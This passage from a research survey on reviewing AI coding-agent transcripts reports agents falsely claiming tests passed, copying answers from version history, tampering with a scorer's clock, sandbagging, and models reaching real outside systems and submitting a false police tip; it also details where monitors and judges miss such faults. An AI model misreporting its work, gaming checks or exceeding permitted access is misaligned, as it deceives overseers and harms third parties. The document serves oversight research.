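When the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, 95% of the effect remained, but controlling for length does not remove the constraint. A better check would pair each plan and log with a report from another session and measure how much of the rise remained. Until someone does this, the drift is plausible but its size is uncertain.

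### "All tests pass" when no test has run

In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" without having run any tests. Its log contained twelve actions that read files or executed commands, and every command was a text search through the test files. Another agent reported creating a pull request, but according to its log, it had only inspected an automated build and read some files.

About a third of the claims in the study described outcomes instead of actions. A viewer can link "I edited the parser" to the edit, but "all tests pass" needs a link to a test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking outcome claims that have no verifying action in the log. For tests, it might be enough to warn the reviewer when there is no test command after the agent's last edit.

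In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from the same collection and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, although it had pushed its changes to the wrong branch. Users had caught all 339 claims, so the subtlest kinds are probably under-represented.

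Blatant cases seem to be much rarer. *Low-Cost Assays* describes small coding tasks that have a hidden check and a shortcut that makes the work look finished. Most of the 14 agent configurations had no runs, out of 12, in which they both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. This is compatible with the 37%, which includes reports with smaller errors such as a wrong count.

### A model judge that favoured the agent

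Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used simple rules to match claims that named a file or command to the log. They sent the claims that the rules could not match to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged whether the log supported them. To test the model, they labeled 99 of the claims it had judged by hand, without looking at its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
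| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 45% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

The errors mostly favoured the agent. The model accepted 37 claims that hand coding rejected, and rejected only 7 that hand coding accepted. It caught 26 of the 63 unsupported claims, a recall of 41%. If an interface had shown a green tick beside each of the 66 claims the model marked as supported, 37 of the ticks would have been wrong according to the hand coding.

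The hand coding may have been strict. In an earlier round that allowed "partial" as an answer, 77% of the judgements were "partial", so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as support. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's own estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported.

A stronger model with better instructions can find unfaithful claims much better. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker based on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log, looks for the kinds of mismatch found in the admitted cases, and returns the evidence for its verdict. They tested it on 2,356 claims from separately sampled reports and compared it with the same model given a plain request to find unfaithful claims.

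| Checker | Recall for unfaithful claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 60% | 79% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |

The published rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. The plain request missed about 195 of them and FaithDetector missed about 63, so instructions matter even with a strong model. The two studies used different claims and coding rules, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over Haiku came from the stronger model.

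An evaluator who wants software to check summaries should first label a sample of claims by hand, including claims that the software accepted. They should count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims separately, because an overall agreement rate can hide leniency. They also need to decide what counts as evidence. For example, FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because no later step confirmed that the file existed. The annotators had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

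### Summaries written from the full record

A separate model that reads the whole transcript might write a more informative summary than the agent does. The nearest measurement is in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to write 4,799 questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed and which risks remained. A model answered 52.0% of them correctly from the agent's accumulated reports, 73.6% from everything displayed in the terminal, and 92.7% from the full record.

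In one task, the agent found that under certain settings a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices. Its reports did not convey this, so the model that read only the reports could not identify what triggered the error.

Xu and colleagues then had reports rewritten from the full record at about the same length. This raised the share of correct answers on 129 checkpoints from 67.2% to 75.5%, but the rewritten reports still lacked most of the information missing from the originals. Adding instructions to focus on particular categories of information made no detectable further difference at that length.

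A report that only mentions an event often leaves out detail the reviewer needs. Two people examined a sample of the lost information and judged that reports had mentioned more than half of it, but with too little detail to answer the question. Adding a bare mention of such events did not improve the answers. Adding evidence raised the score by 19 points compared with a bare mention, though the researchers could see the reference answers when they chose that evidence. In the date-library example, "copied nine lines from a commit dated 9 June" would give the reviewer something to act on, while "inspected the file's history" would be only a mention.

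These scores come from models questioning and grading other models, so they show what a reader could extract under ideal conditions. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) evaluates reports on agent runs, with human annotation of 32 runs. It tests faithfulness only on those 32, because a model judge might be unreliable on long runs.

### Summaries that the agent relies on

Agents also summarise their own work when a run becomes too long for the model to process at once. The agent then continues from the summary, so a mistake in it can cause a fault as well as hide one. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a run in which an agent's summary recorded a payment figure of $531.00 that did not match the transactions the agent had retrieved. The agent used the wrong figure in its final sum.

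Such summaries can also add restrictions or permissions that have no basis in the earlier record. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports that 1.2–2.4% of them contained such a restriction and 0.1–1.3% contained such a permission. Model readers confirmed these cases but read only the summaries that a simple rule had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. A transcript viewer should show where a summary replaced earlier messages and keep those messages available. Otherwise, a reviewer may think the user gave a permission that the agent invented.

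### Shortened reasoning in place of the full text

A model's reasoning can reveal motives that its actions do not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But outside evaluators often receive only part of the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries of their reasoning, and Anthropic's display options include one that shows a model-written summary and one that shows no reasoning text. In the SWE-chat collection, only 11.5% of sessions contained any reasoning, and the median reasoning passage was 40 characters long.

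In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) compared summarised and full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. In their main task, the model estimated a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. The model's estimates tended to fall on that side.

The full reasoning was three to four times as long as the summaries and more often contained signs that the model suspected a test. Clear signs appeared in 5.1% of the full texts and 2.6% of the summaries, and weak signs appeared in 53% of the full texts and 29% of the summaries. A scanner that reads summaries could therefore report about half the rate of test awareness it would find in the full text. Evaluators should not compare rates for two models if they have full reasoning for one and summaries for the other.

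Summaries may also add claims that the full reasoning does not contain. In some summaries, the model appeared to admit that the threshold had influenced the estimate, but none of the full texts included such an admission. Betley and colleagues think the summariser sometimes turned two separate statements into cause and effect. They could not confirm this because they compared separate sets of runs rather than the full and summarised versions of the same reasoning. If they are right, a reviewer who quotes a summary as the model's own reasoning could report an admission that the model never made.

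Seeing no reasoning at all is probably worse. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave misleading hints to models whose full reasoning is available. Someone reading only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

### Links from claims to evidence

Some tools help reviewers check a summary by linking each claim to the part of the transcript that supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents one such tool for coding-agent transcripts. It copies the transcript unchanged and sorts it into records by fixed rules. A language model then groups the records into pieces of work and larger phases, and draws labelled links between them. A "supports" link runs from evidence to a claim, and a "checked_by" link from a change to the test that checked it. The reviewer can follow the links from a claim back to the original commands and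 outputs.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions. In one, an agent added a function to a Python library, and its first version passed the tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handled missing data, added a safeguard and wrote another test. Its final message reported one passing run, while LEDGER's graph showed which test covered which behaviour. The demonstrations include no accuracy figures or trial with reviewers, so they don't show how often the links are right or whether they help people find faults. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model-drawn parts of the graph can be incomplete or wrong, so the interface keeps the original records accessible.

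Other designs make the link between a claim and its source more informative. *TRACER* (2026) ties each sentence of an answer to a tool result and labels it as a quotation, a compression or an inference, so a reader can concentrate on the inferences. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives an example in which software compares a claimed score of 87.4 with the results table, finds 84.7 and marks the claim as failed. This comparison does not rely on a judge who might be too lenient. However, a link alone does not show that the source supports the claim, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) warns that current systems often fail to distinguish between having a citation and having one that is relevant and supports the claim rather than contradicting it.

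Even perfect links would not expose the copying in the date-library run, because every claim in the agent's self-report is true and would link to a real step. To expose it, the software would have to trace backwards from the edit, as an AgentTrails graph might, or list the actions that no claim mentions. In that short run, the list would include the two steps in which the agent searched the project's history and opened the later fix. In the median SWE-chat session, the list would have about 55 entries, so a reviewer would still need help deciding which to read.

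## How quickly search and comparison methods reach a fault

A reviewer who can't read every step has to decide where to start. One way is to describe a behaviour, such as editing the tests, and have software search for it, but this finds only behaviour that somebody thought to describe. Another is to compare groups of runs, such as different models' runs on the same tasks, and read whatever is unusually common in one group. This can find faults that nobody described in advance, but only if they are more common in one group than in the others.

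Researchers have mostly tested search and comparison methods on stored transcripts with known faults, counting how early or how often the faults came up. These tests measure what a method would show a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer would recognise a fault. Only one study below tested whether surfaced patterns helped people, and its participants were three developers and 32 volunteers, not safety evaluators.

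### A map of what agents do

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool that compares groups of runs without a description of any fault. Docent and Inspect Scout, by contrast, start from a question or a rubric. Hodoscope works in six steps:

1. It splits each run into actions. An action is one tool call with its result.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. The summary leaves out the names of files and libraries, so that two agents looking for a function in different projects get nearly the same summary.
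3. A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. A standard method called t-SNE places the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.
5. For each group of runs, the software estimates how densely its actions cluster around each point, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
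6. It lists actions for a person to read, starting with the most distinctive.

The subtraction in step 5 is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ f_g′(p)

where f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, K is the number of groups, and the sum covers every group except g. A positive gap means that the group does this kind of thing more than the others do. On the map, such areas appear in red, and the reviewer can click any point to read the original action.

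To order the actions in step 6, the software gives each one a score:

score(i) = w(Δ_g(x_i)) × (distance from action i to the nearest action already chosen)

The function w turns the gap into a weight, from 0.1 to 1 for positive gaps and from 0 to 0.1 for negative ones. The first choice depends only on the weight. The table shows five invented actions by model A, compared with models B and C.

| Action by model A | Density in A | Average in B and C | Gap | Weight | Distance from first choice | Score for second choice |
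|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens an old commit | 0.20 | 0.02 | +0.18 | 1.0 | chosen first | |
| Lists old commits | 0.18 | 0.04 | +0.14 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Writes a scratch script | 0.10 | 0.06 | +0.04 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Runs the tests | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Edits a source file | 0.12 | 0.22 | −0.10 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The reviewer first sees the agent open an old commit, then write a scratch script. Listing old commits is the second most distinctive action, but it scores low because it is so similar to opening one. The ranking therefore works well for showing a reviewer different kinds of behaviour, but poorly for collecting many examples of one kind.

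If B and C had opened old commits as often as A did, the gap would have been zero and the weight 0.1, the same as for running the tests. The comparison would then have given the reviewer no reason to look there.

### Actions read before the first fault

Zhong and colleagues measured rank to first hit, the number of actions a reviewer would examine, in the order given, before reaching one that is itself misbehaviour. They used three test sets:

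- **Commit0** asks agents to rewrite code that has been removed from a software library. The team compared the model MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 others. Some 17.3% of its actions exploited the library's version history.
- **ImpossibleBench** contains coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The team compared GPT-5's runs on these tasks with its runs on the original, solvable ones. Edits to test files made up 1.1% of its actions on the impossible tasks.
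- **SWE-bench** asks agents to fix reported bugs. The team compared the model iQuest-Coder-V1 with four others. Commands that read the version history made up 3.3% of its actions.

The table gives average ranks over ten repetitions, each using a random half of the actions.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
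| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The random ranks depend almost entirely on how common the misbehaviour was. If K of N actions are hits, the average position of the first hit is (N + 1) / (K + 1), which gives 5.7, 88.5 and 30.1 for these sets. The full method reduced the reading by a factor of 6 on Commit0, where someone reading in random order would have found the problem quickly anyway, and by a factor of about 23 on ImpossibleBench.

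Comparing groups, the method's central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two sets, the software did about as well without comparison by starting with the target model's most densely clustered behavior, because reading the version history formed a tight cluster. Even the ImpossibleBench result is noisy, since the rank without comparison had a standard deviation of 72.

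The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where removing them made the method no better than random order. Without them, actions probably clustered by project instead of by purpose. Choosing actions only for variety, with no density weighting, was worse than random order on all three sets. Outlier detection did badly on SWE-bench even after the researchers tuned it using the correct answers. The method selects actions unlike those of the other groups, but it can't distinguish one-off oddities from repeated behavior.

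The advantage shrinks as the reviewer checks more actions. With the full method, the first 20 actions contained 5.6 hits on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench, compared with 3.3, 0.2 and 0.7 in random order. Someone who only needs to show that a fault exists therefore benefits far more than someone who needs to count how often it occurs.

### Answers left in the version history

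The Commit0 case was a new discovery. The benchmark's creators had removed the code from each library but left the earlier versions in the project's history, where an agent could open them. When Zhong and colleagues compared the models' runs, a cluster of history commands stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. They read representative actions from the cluster and saw the agent find the original code and copy it. In each of their case studies, human review took under ten minutes and covered at most 12 actions.

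*Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes the repair from the perspective of OpenHands, which had published the scores. OpenHands changed the setup so that agents received the project without its history, then reran the evaluations.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Average time before | Average time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 seconds | 1,404 seconds |
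| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 seconds | 2,947 seconds |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 seconds | 1,079 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 seconds | 1,033 seconds |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 seconds | 2,921 seconds |

These scores are all multiples of one sixteenth. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a short version of Commit0 with 16 tasks. If OpenHands used that version, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 8 solved tasks to 3, and each of the other models solved two fewer. A drop of two tasks out of 16 could easily be chance, especially in a table that lists only models whose scores fell. The case against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, because the researchers saw it copying and it took almost four times as long once it couldn't copy.

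The SWE-bench result was a rediscovery of a publicly known fault. The developers of iQuest-Coder-V1 had tested the model on outdated copies of the benchmark that exposed future fixes. Zhong and colleagues describe their test as blind.

Newer models have exploited version histories far more often than older ones, but the newest have done so much less. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined passing runs on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks. Among tasks that every Anthropic model in the comparison passed, they confirmed cheating, often through the version history, on 24% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Fable 5. In a similar comparison of OpenAI models, the share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the newest models, it fell to 11% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test setups differed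 in what agents could access, so these figures describe the recorded runs, not a fixed trait of each model.

The choice of groups also matters. An evaluator who compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol might have seen little difference in how they used the history, because both exploited it on most tasks. GPT-5.1 would have been a much better comparison. Evaluators can't know beforehand which comparison will reveal a difference, so it makes sense to include an older or weaker model and to compare the same model under different task conditions.

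Luo and colleagues cite an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 runs by Opus 4.8. The model searched the version history in 9% of the runs and looked up the published fix elsewhere in 57%, so a scanner for history commands would have missed the more common method. Cursor now removes the history before the agent starts and blocks nearly all network access.

### Reaching a fault and recognising it

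Rank to first hit measures only the first stage of the four-stage account, getting the fault in front of the reviewer. Fixed rules defined what counted as a hit. On SWE-bench, any `git log` or `git show` command by the target model counted, whether or not the model then copied anything. A reviewer who reached such a command at rank 3 would still have to recognize what was wrong with it.

Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, an action from one SWE-bench run in which the agent used `git log` to retrieve the correct fix. The judge labelled the action "a routine investigation step". When the researchers described the known exploit and prompted it again, it immediately identified the action as a problem. This is a single run and an older model, so it can't show how often judges make this mistake, but it does show that a judge may miss a fault it could recognise if given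 a description.

A human reviewer could make the same mistake. The researchers, who were experts on cheating in benchmarks, did all the reviewing in the case studies themselves. Nobody has given the ranked list to other reviewers and measured how many actions they read before reporting the fault. The rules also err in the other direction, because on ImpossibleBench they counted only edits to test files, and a reviewer might have found another form of cheating earlier.

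The ranks also apply only when the reviewer is already reading the right group. There were 15 models on Commit0, so a reviewer who read the first four actions for each would read 60 actions. This is still little work, but more than the rank of 1 suggests.

A reviewer reading one action at a time would reach the first hit after reading less than 5% of the length of an average transcript, but might then need to read much of the run to judge the action. In the date-library example, Hodoscope's summary of step 4 would probably be something like "viewed a past change to a file, for understanding earlier edits". Hodoscope instructs the summarising model to leave out the content of successful outputs, so the summary would omit the commit's date. The copying would then appear on the map beside every honest use of the history. It would stand out only if one group consulted the history unusually often,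 and a single run that did so might not form a visible cluster.

Some faults don't appear in any single action. For example, an agent that keeps trying variations until one scores well by luck may take only ordinary steps. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In one type of task, which contained no real pattern to find, two model judges agreed on 41 cases of cheating. All 41 judgements relied on evidence from the course of the run, not on directly visible code.

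### Searching for a described behaviour

When evaluators already know what they are looking for, a search can be nearly as quick. METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, to measure how well model-based scanners find reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored or ignoring its rules) and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can). People checked 2,690 of the transcripts.

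METR's scanners read each transcript in pieces, with the opening messages repeated for context, and rated it from 0 to 10. The best scanners caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of sound transcripts. METR estimated that its staff could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain reward hacking. A scanner with these rates flags about 58, of which 8.7 are real cases. Someone who reads the flagged transcripts in random order reaches the first real case at about the sixth transcript on average, compared with the 91st if they read all 1,000 in random order. These ranks count whole transcripts, so they are not directly comparable with Hodoscope's.

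MALT is better evidence about explicit misbehaviour than about the subtle kind. METR found its 103 natural examples of reward hacking by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using model-based classification, so the collection lacks any faults that these methods could not find. METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found only models giving up early, which may not be deliberate. It produced most of its sandbagging examples by instructing a model to sandbag, and many of these were obvious.

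When METR hid the agents' reasoning, scanners became worse at detecting sandbagging but not noticeably worse at detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. An agent that gets an answer wrong on purpose can look just like one that made a mistake. METR suggests that finding real sandbagging may require comparing a model's performance across tasks, which supports using comparison even when the behaviour has a clear description.

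Scanners can also miss explicit faults. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program altered the clock so that the scoring script measured a thousandth of the real time. The agent wrote a code comment about shrinking "the notion of time seen by the scorer". The scanner, based on the model o4-mini, gave the run 0 out of 10 and reported that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

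Newer measurements confirm that results depend heavily on the material. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as detectors of reward hacking on six collections of examples. Overall, the best model gave a randomly chosen example of reward hacking a higher score than a clean one 96% of the time. But the four strongest models tested on every collection caught a smaller share of hacks in the two collections of agent runs, one of which was MALT, than in the other four. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points, and the lower figures are the relevant ones for transcript reviewers. Agent runs differ from the other examples in length, format and type of cheating, so it isn't clear which of these causes the drop.

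*Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested a judge based on GPT-5.4 on three versions of the same transcripts. At a 5% false alarm rate, the judge caught 82% of the hacks when given the full transcripts, 62% when the researchers had rewritten the reasoning to remove mentions of hacking, and 44% when given only actions and their results. The rewriting reduced detection most for hacks that resembled legitimate work. METR found a much smaller effect from showing the reasoning, but it had only a few hacking runs with visible reasoning to compare.

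Rank to first hit has a weakness as a measure, because it can change by only a few transcripts even when a scanner catches far fewer hacks. If the scanner in the example above caught 44% of hacks instead of 87%, the flagged transcripts would contain half as many hacks, but the reviewer would reach the first one at about the tenth flagged transcript instead of the sixth.

### Moving from comparison to search

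Once a comparison has revealed a fault, evaluators can write a description of it and use that to search for more cases. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, for example, the researchers gave a language model a rough description and some annotated transcripts, and it drafted a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. They ran the rubric on 100 random runs, checked some of the cases it had marked as severe, compared the results with a small hand-labelled set, and revised it. Only the comparison with the hand-labelled set could reveal cases that the rubric missed.

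Adding examples of a discovered fault does not always improve a search. Zhong and colleagues took six actions from Hodoscope's ImpossibleBench clusters and added them to a judge's existing instructions to look for cheating. At a 5% false alarm rate, the share of cheating caught rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge. The examples may have led GPT-5.4-mini to focus on those patterns and miss others. Evaluators should therefore also test a revised rubric on faults it does not mention.

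Comparison can also help the judge directly. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, created 517 artificial coding transcripts, about half of them clean, and had three software engineers check them. GPT-5.2's score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 45% when it judged transcripts singly to 63% when it judged them in groups. All the models became better at naming the type of hack when more of the group was clean, which is encouraging because most real collections are mostly clean. They still did badly on hacks that depended on context, such as using leaked information, which is the same kind of fault as copying a later fix.

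### Whether surfaced patterns help people

A pattern can distinguish two groups of runs and still be useless to the person reading about it. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a model they were training to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They looked for behaviour that became more or less common during training.

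One method of finding patterns had a language model summarise the games and propose what had changed. The other used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal response to a text into many features, such as one for royal titles. This method then grouped related features into broader patterns.

In the second method, the software surfaced a feature that showed the model sending duplicate messages. Training had given the model a small reward for each message it sent. When the researchers investigated by reading around these duplicates, they noticed that the model had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned it no reward.

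Three developers of the Diplomacy system rated 54 patterns and, on average, judged 90% of the summariser's patterns and 85% of the grouped features helpful. Yan and colleagues then showed 32 volunteers pairs of short excerpts and asked which excerpt in each pair came from later in training. Each person answered with and without a description of a pattern that was supposed to help.

Without a description, people were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy was higher with 7 of the 12 grouped features, but with only 1 of the 6 patterns from the summariser, the source the experts had rated most highly. Some descriptions seem to have misled people. With one about agents using foreign languages, accuracy was 20%, and several of its excerpts contained no foreign language.

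The results for single patterns are very uncertain. The 277 responses, including those given without a description, average about 15 for each of the 18 patterns. Each pattern had its own pairs of excerpts, but Yan and colleagues measured every change from the same 48% average, so a pattern with easy pairs would look more helpful than it was. The excerpts were also short, which put patterns that develop over a whole game at a disadvantage.

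Model judges benefited much more consistently than the volunteers did. On a similar task, 26 of 29 grouped features significantly improved the judges' accuracy. An evaluator who tests surfaced patterns only on model judges could therefore give reviewers descriptions that don't help them. The volunteers' task was easier than transcript review in one respect, because they knew the excerpts differed and only had to say which was which, while a reviewer has to decide whether a difference is a fault.

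## What reviews of real evaluation records found and missed

The tests of search and comparison methods mostly used stored transcripts whose faults the researchers already knew. Anthropic had no list of known faults when it searched its own evaluation records in the summer of 2026. Its reports cover working safety evaluators reviewing transcripts on a very large scale, which almost none of the experiments covered so far studied. But the reports are a company's accounts of its own mistakes, have no comparison group, and include only the faults that somebody found.

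### The July search

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked whether its Claude models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July. Staff stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day after seeing transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. They identified three incidents the next day.

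The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude entered the real systems of three organisations while trying to complete a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find secret text on a practice target. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

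Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone opening runs at random would need to read about 15,400 for an even chance of reaching at least one of the six. Anthropic's staff needed about a day because they knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. A 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs. Nobody outside Anthropic reported the activity either, and the two affected organisations that the company had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed it.

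A reviewer who opened the right transcript could still have missed the fault. The longest timeline that Anthropic published, for a run by Claude Opus 4.7, has more than 2,000 actions. The model attacked its intended target until about action 1,816, when it found the real company. A reviewer who read only the first three quarters of the run would have seen an ordinary, unsuccessful exercise.

### Why the search missed a fourth incident

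In September, Anthropic disclosed another incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, because there were so many and Anthropic wanted to disclose what it found quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR's upcoming independent investigation of the incidents. They scanned them and found the January run.

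The July review therefore failed at surfacing, the stage described in the first section's four-stage account, before any person or machine had judged the transcript. A better rubric or a clearer display would have made no difference, because the reviewers had not selected the run. They noticed the gap only when they had to assemble the records for someone else. This suggests that a second person could check for such gaps with little effort by listing the runs a review should cover, without using the first person's search, and comparing the two lists.

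The January run also contained a clue unrelated to the internet. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried to abandon it. Another misconfiguration made the abandon command fail, and the model tried seven more times. A scanner for repeated attempts to abandon a task might have flagged this run as a broken test months earlier, and a person reviewing it could then have found what else had happened in it.

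### Scanning 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as training environments, the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start) and many evaluations outside cybersecurity.

The scan first flagged the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

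Splitting the work makes sense, since the first stage removed 98% of the material before the more expensive reading began. But even a very accurate second stage can leave people with a lot to check. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read, which would take more than 1,500 hours at ten minutes each. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts people read.

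The scan is good evidence that incidents of this kind were rare in the records it covered. It is weaker evidence that there were no more, because its success in finding four incidents the reviewers already knew about is a poor guide to the share of unknown ones it would catch. It also provides no evidence about faults that leave no trace of internet access. The agent in the date-library example works entirely inside its copy of the project, so the scan's first stage would probably have discarded its transcript.

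### A false tip that took ten weeks to find

"Similar or worse severity" also left room for milder incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
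- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than in the earlier incidents, so the October report does not contradict the September one.

Such an action can look ordinary, as the case that drew the most attention shows. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip falsely suggesting that it might have seen someone near the scene. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal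 data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

A scanner that checked the run against those rules could easily have passed it. A person skimming a list of such runs would see an agent filling in a form, which was close to what the task asked for, and would see the problem only if they noticed whose form it was.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | What led to the discovery |
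|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August or early September | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| Three incidents in the July report | April onwards | 24 July | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Not stated |

The last discovery date, which Bot Mutiny quotes from the news site TechCrunch, means that the tip went unnoticed for 72 days. The police learned of it in the second week of October and told reporters that the delay was "unacceptable". The police had also missed the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it, marked as spam in the website's records, only after Anthropic contacted them.

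Anthropic has since built software that blocked all of the described cases when tested on them. Measuring how well it finds new cases would require testing it on ones its designers had not seen. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

### How the reading of the incidents changed

Reviewers still had to interpret the transcripts they found. In its July report, Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the model in a test. The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they reached were part of a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements as what the models believed. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models, an internal research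 model, had recognised a real company and stopped.

By the end of August, Anthropic was describing two faults in the models as well as the operational failure, and the September assessment set out both faults in full. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic acknowledged that its July report had inferred the models' beliefs too confidently from their statements.

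Much of the new evidence came from altered transcripts. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen action, changed the information the model saw, and let the model continue from there many times. This tests whether a stated reason caused the behaviour. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is simulated, it should stop when it sees clear signs that the target is real.

| Model | July reading | What the later tests found |
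|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Signs of a real system changed what it said far more than what it did |
| Internal research model | Recognised a real company and stopped | When rerun from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Knew the target was real and continued | Signs that it lacked permission stopped it; signs that the target was real did not |

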